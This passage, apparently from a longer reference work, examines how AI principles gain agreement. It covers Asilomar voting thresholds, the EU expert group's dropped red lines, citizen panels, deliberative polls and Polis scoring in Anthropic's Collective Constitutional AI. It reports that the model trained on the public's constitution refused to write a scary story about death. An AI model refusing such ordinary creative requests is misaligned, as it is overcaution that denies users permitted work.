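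Each rejection might have come from a different person, so the organisers could be certain that 90 per cent of voters supported the whole list only if the rejections across all 23 principles added up to no more than 10 per cent of the number of voters. That is an average of at most 0.43 per cent of voters rejecting each principle. With 160 voters, it allows 16 rejections in total, or less than one per principle.

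In a related puzzle, known as the discursive dilemma, each item on a list can win a majority even though the list as a whole does not. This can happen with just three voters and three principles, if people support a list only when they support everything in it.

| Voter | Developers should publish safety tests | A doctor should confirm every AI diagnosis | Governments should license large AI systems | The whole list |
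|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Campaigner | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lawyer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 0–3 |

A chair can accurately announce that the group adopted all three principles if it voted on them one at a time, or that it unanimously rejected the list if it held a single vote on the whole.

If every principle on a list needs 90 per cent approval, at most 40 per cent of voters can have rejected any part of a four-principle list, so a majority must have accepted all of it. With five principles, half of the voters may have rejected at least one, and the whole list may no longer have a majority. The Asilomar list has 23 principles, so the 90 per cent threshold does not guarantee that a majority accepted all of them.

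In practice people compromise, so the engineer might accept licensing to get the other two principles. That would be group acceptance rather than belief. An organiser can find out whether people accept the whole list by asking them at the end. Publishing the individual ballots without names would also let anyone count how many people approved every principle.

### Why a high threshold favours general wording

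People who share an aim often disagree about how to pursue it, so each detail in a principle is likely to lose some votes. If every concrete detail, such as a deadline, a ban or a named regulator, put off 5 per cent of the people who would otherwise have approved, a principle with one detail would get 95 per cent, one with two would get 90.25 per cent, and one with three would get 85.7 per cent. A principle could therefore include at most two details and still meet a 90 per cent threshold, compared with five at 75 per cent and thirteen at a simple majority. When several versions of a principle compete, the one with the fewest details has the best chance of passing.

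This model is crude, because a detail can also win votes. Some people distrust a statement that commits nobody to anything, and in the Delphi research longer and more abstract statements drew more moderate ratings. One of the Asilomar principles is fairly specific and requires any AI system involved in a court's decision to provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. The organisers could best test the model by comparing the winning versions with the losing ones, if they still have them.

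Much of the final list does look as the model predicts. Under the principles, AI systems should be safe, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible", and planning for risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference and signed the list, asked in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), "Who can object to the safety one?" He was less happy with "commensurate", because it could refer to how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, or the two multiplied together. He worried that under the last reading, an enormous but very improbable catastrophe could outweigh everything else. He signed because he thought the institute had usefully consolidated earlier lists, but he expected that clarifying the result would take work.

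Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, also signed with a reservation, which the Future of Life Institute published. It concerned the Capability Caution principle, which holds that, without a consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Weld agreed, because as a scientist he opposed any unjustified assumptions. But he thought the principle implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and that this distracted from nearer problems such as job losses and terrorists using AI.

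Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who also signed, took the same sentence as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that. Both men support the principle but would presumably give quite different advice about which risks to work on.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, defended this openness when Gizmodo asked about the principle that research should aim at "beneficial intelligence". "We hope people will interpret it in many ways," he said. He wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools as well as how to make them stronger and faster. Such openness is reasonable if the list is meant to start a conversation, and the organisers said in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that they hoped it would supply "material for vigorous discussion". But it makes the 90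 per cent figure much less useful as support for a particular policy.

### The guest list

Aguirre also told Gizmodo why the organisers relied so much on specialists. He said they wanted a diverse group, but also wanted to ground the process in the knowledge of developers, who understand what AI systems can do and where they may be going. This reasoning has some merit, since outsiders would have struggled to judge, for example, whether AI systems that improve themselves need a principle of their own. Developers would also have to follow most of the principles, so it is useful to know which ones they accept.

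Blue and Hogan object that only invited guests could shape the list. The public could read the principles and watch the talks afterwards, but had no say in the agenda. They argue that people whom AI already harms, often because of race, sex or poverty, had no voice at the conference, while the people and institutions behind it had a financial interest in AI. In their view the list promotes longtermism, an outlook that gives great weight to protecting people in the distant future, and draws attention away from present harms. Their complaint about who set the agenda is stronger than the one about longtermism, which seems overstated as a description of the text because only 5 of the 23 principles come under the heading "Longer-term Issues".

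They also name six leading critics of the AI industry as absent, though one of the six, Meredith Whittaker, is in the caption to the group photograph. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, spoke on a panel, as did Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. But the other five critics are not in the caption, and those who attended were a small minority.

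The 90 per cent rule gave any such minority more power to block principles than to add them. With 159 people voting, 16 critics could have blocked any principle they disliked, but they would have needed 128 other votes to add one. A high threshold therefore protects minorities from statements they reject, but it doesn't help those whose main concern is missing from the list.

Bill Hibbard, who writes about AI safety, had this problem. He had attended the institute's previous conference, in Puerto Rico in 2015, but was not invited to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) argued that the public should know what every advanced AI system is for and how it works. The list requires explanations only when AI causes harm or takes part in a court's decision, which he called helpful but much too narrow. He refused to sign because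 signing would have meant accepting the omission. An item-by-item survey can't record an objection like his, which is to something missing from the list.

Some guests also had ties to the host. At least 25 were winners of the institute's grants who gave talks at a workshop just before the conference, and another nine were local organisers. Together they made up about a fifth of the attendees. Many were obvious people to invite, and nothing suggests that they voted as a bloc. But the organisers had no way to work out the level of support among AI researchers from 90 per cent support among the attendees.

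### The California resolution

In April 2018 Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced a resolution supporting the principles. Plural's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors. The Assembly passed the resolution in June and the Senate in August. The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) expresses support for all 23 principles "as guiding values" for the development of AI and for related public policy, but it imposes no requirements on anyone.

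California's legislators voted on the list as a whole, which the conference apparently never did. The Senate vote was unanimous, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018) lists hearings of 20 minutes in an Assembly committee, 6 on the Assembly floor, 31 in a Senate committee and 5 on the Senate floor. They total 62 minutes, or less than three minutes per principle.

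Kiley relied partly on the reputation of earlier supporters. He told Techwire, a news service covering technology in government, that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the list and that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had endorsed it. After the Senate vote, the Future of Life Institute also named the legislature as a prominent supporter. If legislators mainly deferred to the experts, their votes are weak evidence that the principles are good, because they repeat the experts' judgement.

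Members of the Assembly tried again in 2023 with another resolution, ACR 96. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "virtually identical" to the first. The committee's analysts wrote that more than six years amounted to several lifetimes in technology, but that the principles were as relevant as ever. Their general wording probably helps, since it includes few details that could go out of date.

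CalMatters (2023) records a 74 to 0 vote in the Assembly. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the resolution as enacted in 2024. But neither CalMatters nor Plural's *ACR 96* (2023) shows any step after its referral to a Senate committee in August 2023, so the resolution most likely never passed the Senate.

The 2023 text also describes the signatories generously. It says that 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 "leaders in government, industry, and academia" signed the list. These add up to 5,720, the total on the open web form, where the Future of Life Institute calls the second group "others".

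### The Asilomar principles of April 2026

Later meetings in the Asilomar tradition have handled agreement differently. At a 2025 summit marking fifty years since the conference on recombinant DNA, participants drafted 27 recommendations that they called entreaties. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, each needed the endorsement of only 10 per cent of attendees. At that threshold, a proposal can pass even if most attendees oppose it, and two groups can each publish a recommendation that the other rejects. An entreaty therefore shows that an idea had some support among attendees, but readers need the number of endorsements to know how much.

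Experts met at a conference at Asilomar on 8 and 9 April 2026 to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), published that June, lists seven principles. The conference secretariat adopted them in its own name, "on the basis of deliberations among more than 100 experts". It did not claim that the experts had voted for the principles or agreed with them.

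Some of these principles go into much more detail than the 2017 list. AI systems "must not initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause the use of nuclear weapons". Civilian and military authorities must be able to audit any AI system that supports decisions about nuclear weapons, and states should deploy new nuclear command systems only when those systems have been shown to make the use of nuclear weapons less likely. The 2017 list's one principle on weapons is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided.

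The difference fits the model, because a secretariat that speaks only for itself doesn't need 90 per cent of a conference to agree. But the narrower subject could explain the difference equally well, and the first of the seven ("AI must protect human survival") is as general as any of the 2017 principles. A government official would have to ask the experts to find out how many of them support the audit requirement.

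## Negotiating a common text in an expert group

Delphi panellists and the voters at Asilomar judged statements one at a time, so their disagreements were recorded as percentages, though the organisers didn't always publish them. An expert group that must publish a single text usually has no such percentages. Its members argue over a sentence until they find a version that nobody will refuse to sign, and readers see only that version.

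Suppose half of a group wants the sentence "Police must not use face recognition in public places" and the other half thinks the police should be free to use it. Both halves could probably sign "Police use of face recognition in public places raises serious concerns and must be proportionate", because each can hope to win the later argument over what "proportionate" means. A Delphi panel would have reported 50 per cent support for a ban, whereas this group reports a unanimous text without one.

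Negotiation also gives some members much more influence than others. Whoever writes the first draft shapes most of the text, because others have to object to change it and most people will contest only a few sentences. The chair can decide when the group has spent long enough on a point. A deadline gives more leverage to anyone who would be content with no text, because the others need one. The group can also drop proposals, as happened with third-party evaluation in the FUTURE-AI project, and readers of the final text can't tell that anyone made them.

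### The NIH's overnight statements

The NIH limited some of these problems in its consensus conferences by keeping interested parties off the panel and giving it less than a day to draft, which left little time for lobbying or haggling over clauses. But a planning committee set the questions in advance, which gave the committee a great deal of influence, and panellists had only a few hours to raise second thoughts.

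Kosecoff and colleagues (1987), in *Effects of the National Institutes of Health Consensus Development Program on Physician Practice*, compared hospital records from before and after consensus conferences to check whether doctors followed the conferences' advice on subjects including breast cancer and caesarean birth. The conferences had moderate success in reaching the right doctors but mostly failed to change what those doctors did.

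The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues in *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015) that the conferences also tended to come too late to settle anything, because specialists had typically reached their own consensus before the NIH convened a panel. For example, the panel at the 1994 conference on stomach ulcers recommended antibiotics for patients infected with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, but clinical trials had already persuaded most researchers. This happened partly because the NIH wanted topics with enough evidence for a panel to reach a conclusion, and by the time that much evidence exists, specialists have usually reached the conclusion too.

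Solomon thinks the conferences worked mainly as persuasion. A neutral panel and an open hearing gave authority to conclusions that specialists already held, which might have helped other doctors adopt them. That would still be worthwhile, but Kosecoff and colleagues' results suggest it didn't happen very often.

When an NIH panel did take on a live dispute, its statement didn't necessarily end it. In January 1997 a panel considered whether all women in their forties should have regular mammograms, and concluded that the evidence did not support a single recommendation for everyone. The published statement included a minority report. Within weeks the US Senate voted 98 to 0 for a resolution supporting screening, and that March the National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, recommended mammograms every one or two years for this age group. Groups that write AI principles are usually in a similar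 position, since their members and audiences still disagree when they start, but they have no clinical trials to appeal to.

### Accepting a text without believing it

If a group still disagrees when its time runs out, it could publish nothing or pretend to agree. The philosopher John Beatty and the political theorist Alfred Moore defend another option in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010). They argue that a group of experts can speak with one voice without all believing the same thing, as long as they deliberate properly and then agree to let a position stand as the group's. They call this "deliberative acceptance", a demanding form of what this reference calls group acceptance.

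Beatty and Moore think a group's joint position is more trustworthy when a minority still disagrees with it. If nobody disagrees, an outsider can't tell whether the group tested its position or never heard a serious objection. If two members of a panel of twelve still think the majority is wrong, but agree that the discussion was fair and that the majority's view should be the panel's, the view has survived criticism from people well placed to criticise it. They also worry that expecting unanimity encourages experts to hide their disagreements, which makes it harder for the public to judge them.

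On this account, an outsider learns more about the quality of the discussion than about what each expert believes, but only if the group reports its disagreement. "Ten of us believe this, and the other two accept it as our position after a fair hearing" is much more informative than "we agreed". The two members' reasons for accepting the text also matter. If a member accepts a text because the deadline is tomorrow or because she wants to be invited again, her acceptance is very weak evidence that the discussion was good.

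### The EU's 52 experts

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, set up a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The Commission wanted ethics guidelines within nine months and recommendations on policy and investment soon after.

The members included employees of Google, IBM, SAP, Nokia and Airbus, as well as academics, trade unionists and campaigners for consumers and digital rights. Counts of how many came from each sector differ. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who was a member, put 23 under companies, 19 under academia and 10 under civil society in slides published by the European Parliament. He also counted four philosophers. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 26 from industry, including lobby groups, which would be half. Loi (2019), in *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, counted 24 from business and only 5 from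 civil society. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists 51 members. Seventeen of them worked for companies or investment firms, five for business associations and one as a consultant, so 23 looks right for business as a whole. Business was probably the largest bloc, though not a majority.

Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, explains its rules in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Members were to adopt the text by consensus and vote only if that failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. Smuha argues that these rules prevented any faction from imposing its views on the others. This is true of adding material to the text, but the consensus rule also makes it easier for a faction to keep material out.

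Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were initially asked to define "red lines", meaning things nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held several workshops and came up with a number of red lines, including research on autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that the head of the lobby group DigitalEurope had made sure it was removed. The head of DigitalEurope declined to comment, so this account comes only from the side that wanted to keep the term.

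Klöver and Fanta report that "red lines" and "non-negotiable" no longer appear in the final guidelines. Members had already removed both terms before the public draft of 18 December 2018, which covers Metzinger and Bergmann's topics under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". A reader who compared only the two published versions would therefore not learn that the group had considered red lines.

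The members also wrote in the draft that they "did not reach agreement" on how far these areas raised concerns, and they asked the public for help. They added a second warning to a subsection on long-term risks, which covered conscious AI, AI that makes its own moral judgements, and AI that improves itself without supervision.

The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). According to the timetable in Metzinger's slides, the members planned to agree in principle on the first two of three chapters by 14 February and to finish the document on 18 and 19 March. The comments didn't settle the argument about long-term risks, because the commenters were as divided as the group. Klöver and Fanta report that two academic members, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to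 withdraw if these concerns stayed in the text. Smuha recalls that the group debated the subject until the last hour of its last meeting.

All the members signed, and none wrote a dissenting opinion. The guidelines came out on 8 April 2019 with a notice near the front that the members support the overall framework but do not necessarily agree with every statement. In the terms used earlier, this is group acceptance of the document as a whole. The notice is honest, but it falls short of what Beatty and Moore ask for because it leaves out which statements were disputed and by how many members.

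### Comparing the draft with the final text

Both versions are public, and their passages on scoring citizens differ. The draft contained the sentence "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." A few pages later, however, it allowed scoring in limited areas if the procedure was transparent, which suggests that the group had not made up its mind. The final version omits the quoted sentence. It keeps the later passage but adds a requirement that scoring have a clear justification, and extends the warning about large-scale scoring of people's morals to cover private organisations as well as public authorities.

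Either industry pressure or ordinary editing could explain the loss of "never". Loi and his co-authors, writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and a group of Swiss researchers, complained that the draft's treatment of scoring was unclear. The expert group's members wanted people to be able, ideally, to opt out of even limited kinds of scoring. Loi and his co-authors asked whether somebody who opted out of being graded could still get an education, and whether a spammer could opt out of spam filters. These are fair questions, and the people who asked them had no obvious interest in protecting industry.

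The passage on conflicts between principles also became stricter. The draft said only that there was "no set way to deal with such trade-offs". The final version says that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the AI system should not go ahead in that form. Metzinger's complaint that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles therefore seems slightly too strong. But he was right about specific uses, because the new rule doesn't name any application that would fail it. In practice, the organisation building a system would often decide whether a trade-off was acceptable.

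The discussion of long-term risks shrank to a short paragraph, and its examples moved to a footnote. There the members recorded that some of them took these risks seriously and many considered them unrealistic. Metzinger saw the change as a serious loss. The footnote is still one of the more useful notes in the document for an outsider, because it at least shows that the members disagreed and which side was larger.

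A less famous change was the removal of beneficence, or "do good", the first of the draft's five principles. The final version has four. Smuha lists this among the most controversial points, and says that on such points members often did not divide by the kind of organisation they came from. That fits the dispute over long-term risks, where academics were on both sides, but it doesn't rule out a simpler split between industry and its critics over red lines.

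Comparing versions can't show who asked for a change or why. The members also planned worked examples on health care, driving, insurance, and profiling and law enforcement, but these never appeared in the final guidelines. Smuha says the group ran out of time to test its checklist on real cases, so it asked the Commission to run a trial with outside organisations instead. A reader who had only the versions to compare might assume that somebody objected to the examples. According to the European Commission, the trial ended in December 2019 and the group presented a revised checklist in July 2020.

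### Ethics washing and the case for compromise

As soon as the guidelines appeared, Metzinger called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in a newspaper article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He also accused industry of using ethical debate to put off regulation. This is usually called ethics washing, which he defined in his slides as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid, deter or replace policy and regulation.

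The term was already in use. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits it to a talk Chris Marsden gave in May 2018, a month before the EU group first met. Wagner also proposed minimum conditions for taking an ethics process seriously, including early and regular participation by outsiders, independent oversight, openness about why decisions were made, and a clear statement of what happens when ethical commitments conflict with the law. The EU group did reasonably well on participation, and it published a summary of the comments and how it had dealt with them. But it removed the red lines before consulting anyone outside, so the public had no chance to object to the decision Metzinger cared about most.

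Despite his anger, Metzinger called the guidelines both "a compromise of which I am not proud" and the best in the world on the subject. He told the Parliament that they were much better than anything China or the United States had. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had helped him draft passages that the group did not use, shared his disappointment. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes Metzinger's view that the document's legal basis in European values was excellent and its abstract principles at least acceptable. But Metzinger thought the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. He signed anyway, a clear example of accepting a text without fully believing it.

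Smuha defends the compromise. The Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, and an expert group has no power to make law, so she thinks critics who wanted binding rules directed their complaints to the wrong body. She also argues that ethics and law complement each other. After commenters raised the danger of ethics washing, the group set up a small legal team to review the text. The final version treats obeying the law and acting ethically as separate requirements, and the members repeated that they did not want to replace or deter regulation.

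Metzinger's definition depends on motives, which are hard to check, but the timing of regulation is easier to check. The guidelines did not prevent regulation, even if some companies hoped they would, but they did cause some delay. In November 2018 the group interrupted its discussion of new laws because members feared that the guidelines would be late. It still published its policy recommendations roughly on schedule, in June 2019, and used them to call for work on binding rules to address the "critical concerns". It also recommended a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale, which it had been unwilling to put in the guidelines less than three months earlier. Perhaps members who disliked prohibitions in a voluntary code found them more natural in advice to legislators.

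Metzinger was still unimpressed when the Commission published a policy paper on AI in February 2020. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, he and another member of the group, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results. They concluded that the ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

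### Which red lines returned in the AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's prohibitions took effect in February 2025. The table compares the Act with the draft on the four red lines that Klöver and Fanta list.

| Proposed red line | Draft guidelines, December 2018 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Government scoring of citizens | "Never" in one passage, but allowed in limited areas in another | Bans scoring by public or private bodies if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
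| Identifying people by their faces | Strong concerns where neither existing law nor the protection of core values clearly justifies it | Bans real-time use by police in public places, with exceptions such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack |
| AI systems that hide what they are | People must know, or be able to find out, that they are dealing with AI | No ban, but providers must generally tell people unless it is obvious |
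| Research on autonomous weapons | Fundamental ethical concerns, and support for a European Parliament resolution on binding rules | Outside the Act, which excludes purely military systems |

Two of the four returned as conditional prohibitions. One became a duty to inform people, and the Act does not cover the fourth. Legislators also added other bans, including one on most systems that infer the emotions of employees or pupils.

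This partly vindicates Metzinger, because Europe was able to prohibit some specific uses of AI. The conditions suggest that his opponents also had a point, since legislators who wanted to ban scoring and face recognition still had to decide which cases to allow. They did not have to satisfy everyone, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments can adopt a law over the objections of a minority. The absence of red lines in 2019 shows only that the group could not agree to include them. It is not evidence that Europeans, or even most of the 52 experts, were against them.

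### A list that admits to disagreement

Some organisers avoid the problem of negotiating a common text by not asking for agreement. The seventh Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and the rule of law, took place in London on 4 December 2025. In one closed session, 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from governments, AI companies, universities and campaign groups, discussed which AI risks nobody should ever permit. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* presents the results under seven headings, such as loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

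The organisers state near the start that the specific red lines and recommendations "do not represent full consensus among participants", and describe them as ideas that came up in the discussions and attracted notable support. Some proposals are far more specific than anything in the EU guidelines, such as an outright ban on AI systems that update their own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) in real time without human involvement. The organisers also report objections, such as the argument that any limit on self-improvement would be arbitrary because companies already use AI to improve AI.

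A group that had to sign a common text would probably have dropped several of these proposals, or softened them until they were hard to recognise. The drawback of not requiring a common text is that readers don't know how much support each proposal had. Participants spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks to them. The Future Society then analysed anonymised transcripts with the help of a software platform, and it doesn't define "notable support". The proposed ban on self-updating systems might have had sixty backers or six. The organisers could have held an anonymous vote on each red line before participants left and published the totals.

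## Putting principles to members of the public

Specialists wrote most of the lists described so far. Finding out what everyone else thinks is harder, because most people have never considered, say, whether a software agent should ask permission before it pays a bill, but many will answer a survey question about it anyway. Organisers have tried to get more considered answers by giving people information and time to talk, or by letting them write the statements themselves.

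### The Danish consensus conference

In a Danish consensus conference, a small panel of citizens questions experts and writes a joint report. According to the encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences*, the Danish Board of Technology started work several months before parliament had to address an issue, and the panel wrote recommendations that all its members could endorse.

According to Process Arts' guide for organisers, *Consensus Conference+Method*, a planning committee selects about 14 citizens and is responsible for the fairness of the process, and a professional facilitator helps the citizens prepare. The citizens write the questions and help choose which experts give evidence, an agenda-setting role that Open University teaching material calls critical.

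This gives the participants far more control than they have in most consultations about AI. If a panel thought that a list of AI principles should cover who profits from the technology, it could ask the experts about that and write about their answers. Bill Hibbard had no such opportunity at Asilomar in 2017, where he objected to an omission from the list.

The panel's small size is a weakness. Involve's *Consensus Conference*, a guide from a British charity that promotes public participation, warns that small samples may exclude minorities and that the conferences are expensive. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, a random panel of 14 has a 49 per cent chance of including none of its members. Organisers can reserve places, but only for groups they think of. The panellists also have to agree on one text by a deadline, so they may accept sentences they don't believe, as members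 of expert groups do.

### How far opinions move, and for how long

In a deliberative poll, organisers only compare participants' survey answers from before and after the discussion, so participants don't write a joint text. In the better studies, organisers also survey a control group of similar people who did not attend, because opinions might have changed that week anyway.

The best-known recent example is America in One Room, which brought together more than 500 randomly selected registered voters in 2019 to discuss five national issues. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) uses the event to study whether discussion brings Republicans and Democrats closer together. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* reports that three national experiments reduced partisan division on many contested issues and that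 participants revised their opinions, "in many cases, dramatically". The lab promotes the method, but large shifts are plausible, since support for disclosing lobbying fell by 30 points at the 2010 London event.

A year after America in One Room, participants had mostly returned to their earlier policy views and feelings about the other party, according to PolicyEd, a public policy education site run by the Hoover Institution. But those who had started with little interest in politics were more likely than similar people in the control group to know who controlled Congress, to think their own views worth listening to, and to vote. Norman Bradburn and his co-authors also found significant differences in actual voting about a year after the event.

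Participants who return to their earlier views after a deliberative poll haven't necessarily corrected a mistake, since they may have forgotten a good argument or gone home to friends who never heard it. But a company that wants to know what its customers will accept next year should be careful with the poll's results, because almost none of those customers will have attended the weekend of deliberation. An organiser who publishes principles based on such a poll could repeat the survey a year later and publish those figures too.

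Discussion can also make a disagreement more orderly without reducing it. Suppose nine people are choosing between banning face recognition, licensing it and leaving it alone, and they rank the options like this:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | Ban, license, leave alone | Ban, license, leave alone |
| Three people | License, leave alone, ban | License, leave alone, ban |
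| Three people | Leave alone, ban, license | Leave alone, license, ban |

Before the discussion, the group's majority preferences form a cycle. By six votes to three, it prefers a ban to licensing, licensing to leaving the technology alone, and leaving it alone to a ban. During the discussion, the three people who most want to leave the technology alone decide that their second choice is licensing, the lighter form of control, rather than a ban. Licensing now beats both alternatives by six to three. Nobody's first choice has changed, so a survey that asked only for first choices would show three votes for each option both before and after the discussion.

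We don't know how often this happens in real discussions about AI. But *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, and warns that standard measures of polarisation may miss the resulting patterns. Organisers could at least look for these patterns by asking participants to rank the options.

### What the Montréal workshops changed

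On 3 November 2017 the Université de Montréal published a draft declaration on AI and invited people to help rewrite it. The organisers wanted recommendations with "strong democratic legitimacy". They held 15 workshops over three months, with more than 500 citizens, experts and representatives of interested organisations.

The draft of the Montréal Declaration had seven values, and the final version has ten principles. Sharing4Good's *Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* lists both sets.

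| | Headings |
|---|---|
| In both versions | Well-being, autonomy, privacy, democracy, responsibility |
| Only in the draft | Justice, knowledge |
| Only in the final version | Solidarity, equity, inclusion, caution, environmental sustainability |

Some of this is probably reorganisation, as equity and inclusion could both have come under justice. Caution and sustainability look like real additions.

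It is harder to say how much of the change came from the public, because experts sat in the same workshops as citizens. The full report on the *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also covers online surveys, proposals that people sent in, and a second set of activities in autumn 2018. A new principle could have come from any of these sources or from the drafters. The organisers could have settled this by recording who asked for each change.

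### Polis and its consensus score

Workshops for hundreds of people take months. Polis is an online platform that lets more people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Software then sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted, so the organisers don't need to know anyone's party or age.

Polis can rank the statements by group-informed consensus, also called group-aware consensus. To score a statement, it takes the share of each group that agrees with it and multiplies those shares together. The score runs from 0, when nobody in at least one group agrees, to 1, when everybody in every group does.

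Suppose 1,000 people fall into one group of 900 and another of 100:

| | Support in the group of 900 | Support in the group of 100 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Statement B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 |

An organiser who counts votes would choose A, and one who uses the score would choose B. The smaller group nearly has a veto, because A could score at most 0.20 even if all 900 people in the larger group agreed with it. The score is therefore sensible for producing a list that both groups can accept, but it gives the wrong result if the aim is to report what most people want.

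The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement with 85 per cent support in each of two groups scores 0.72, but with the same support in each of three groups it scores 0.61. A threshold chosen for one consultation can therefore be much too strict for another.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) instead ranks statements by their lowest level of support in any group. This also favours B over A, but the two methods can disagree. A statement with 95 per cent support in one group and 70 per cent in the other scores 0.67 on Polis and beats B. It ranks below B by lowest support, because B has at least 75 per cent in each group.

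Neither method protects a minority that isn't counted as its own group. If 50 disabled people are spread evenly across both groups and are the only ones to reject a statement, the statement still has 95 per cent support in each group and scores 0.90.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. During training, a model compares two responses and picks the one that fits a principle better. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how they replaced the company's list with one from the public.

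The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. To show what a suitable statement looked like, they started with 21 examples, seven of them from Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

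The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because they thought changing the constitution could not make the model do it. The average participant voted on about one statement in seven.

Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, to make the training comparable. The resulting minimum score was 0.723, or about 85 per cent support in both groups, and it would have been lower if Anthropic's constitution had been longer. The researchers acknowledge that there was no "true" threshold.

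They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which gave 75 principles. About half of the concepts overlapped with Anthropic's list, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The groups were divided on two statements that failed. One put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the other put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. This disagreement does not appear in the 75 principles.

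*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is partly unfair, since the score is designed to stop a large group from outvoting a small one, but the objection does hold for people whose views don't form a group of their own.

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. These results don't show whether the model followed the public's principles, which the researchers had no direct way to measure. *C3AI* (February 2025) still described that question as uninvestigated.

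A model trained on principles the public voted for may not behave as the voters intended. For example, the public's constitution includes the principle "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model declined and Anthropic's wrote one. People who wanted AI to be less scary probably didn't mean that it should refuse to write ghost stories. Participants didn't get to review the final wording, and the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

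The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it reported adding a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from this research.

### Stanford's forums with AI companies

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run deliberative polls on AI with several companies. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on one about generative AI that the lab ran with Meta. It had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Tech Policy Press' *Let the public govern AI* describes two such forums, covering six countries, and reports a recurring theme that people were open to various uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed. Few companies would object to that, because it doesn't specify what counts as properly informing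 someone.

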